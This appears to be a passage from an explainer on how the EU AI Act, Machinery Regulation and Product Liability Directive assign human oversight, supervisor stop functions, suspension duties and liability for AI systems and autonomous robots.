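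Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The provider might build in a screen that shows the reasons for each ranking, and instruct the employer to have a recruiter review every rejection. Anthropic divides responsibility similarly, with the company training the model and customers deciding what it may access.

Article 14 divides work between the provider and the deployer, so it doesn't settle whether a safeguard should be inside the system or in its environment. A deployer could do its part by changing a permission inside the agent's harness, and a provider could supply a separate gateway as part of its product. The article requires the two kinds of measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't rank them. Because it concerns oversight by people, a gateway that automatically refuses requests would probably count only as a tool that helps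 someone exercise that oversight.

The Act is clearer about what happens when someone finds a fault. A deployer must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The provider must then correct the system, disable it or take it off the market. Outsiders like the Austin district can complain to a regulator but can't order a suspension. The Act would not have covered most of the Austin case, because it leaves the approval of road vehicles largely to separate laws.

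The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

### The Machinery Regulation: a supervisor who can stop the robot

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function where relevant. The function sends information to a remote supervisor, who can use it only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate when the function isn't active.

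The regulation requires a connection between an onboard part and an outside part, but it doesn't specify where the supervisor's information must come from. The supervisor must be able to see, directly or indirectly, the area where the machine moves and works. Ceiling cameras or cameras on the robot could provide that view, but a fault in the robot's own cameras could mislead both the robot and its supervisor. The regulation also doesn't limit how many robots one person may supervise, and a supervisor watching 100 robots may react too late to help.

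The regulation lets the maker protect people nearby with a guarded enclosure, a machine that can detect people and obstacles, or both. If a warehouse owner adds their own control system and the change creates a new hazard that the maker hadn't planned for, the owner may take on the manufacturer's legal duties for it. Agility's outside controller created such a hazard because a communication fault could make the robot fall.

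The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out who pays when a defective product hurts someone, which neither law does. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A maker can be liable for a defect that it introduced in an update or failed to repair with one. If a defective robot and another company's defective camera system together injure someone, the injured person can claim the full amount from either maker, and the two companies then settle their shares between themselves.
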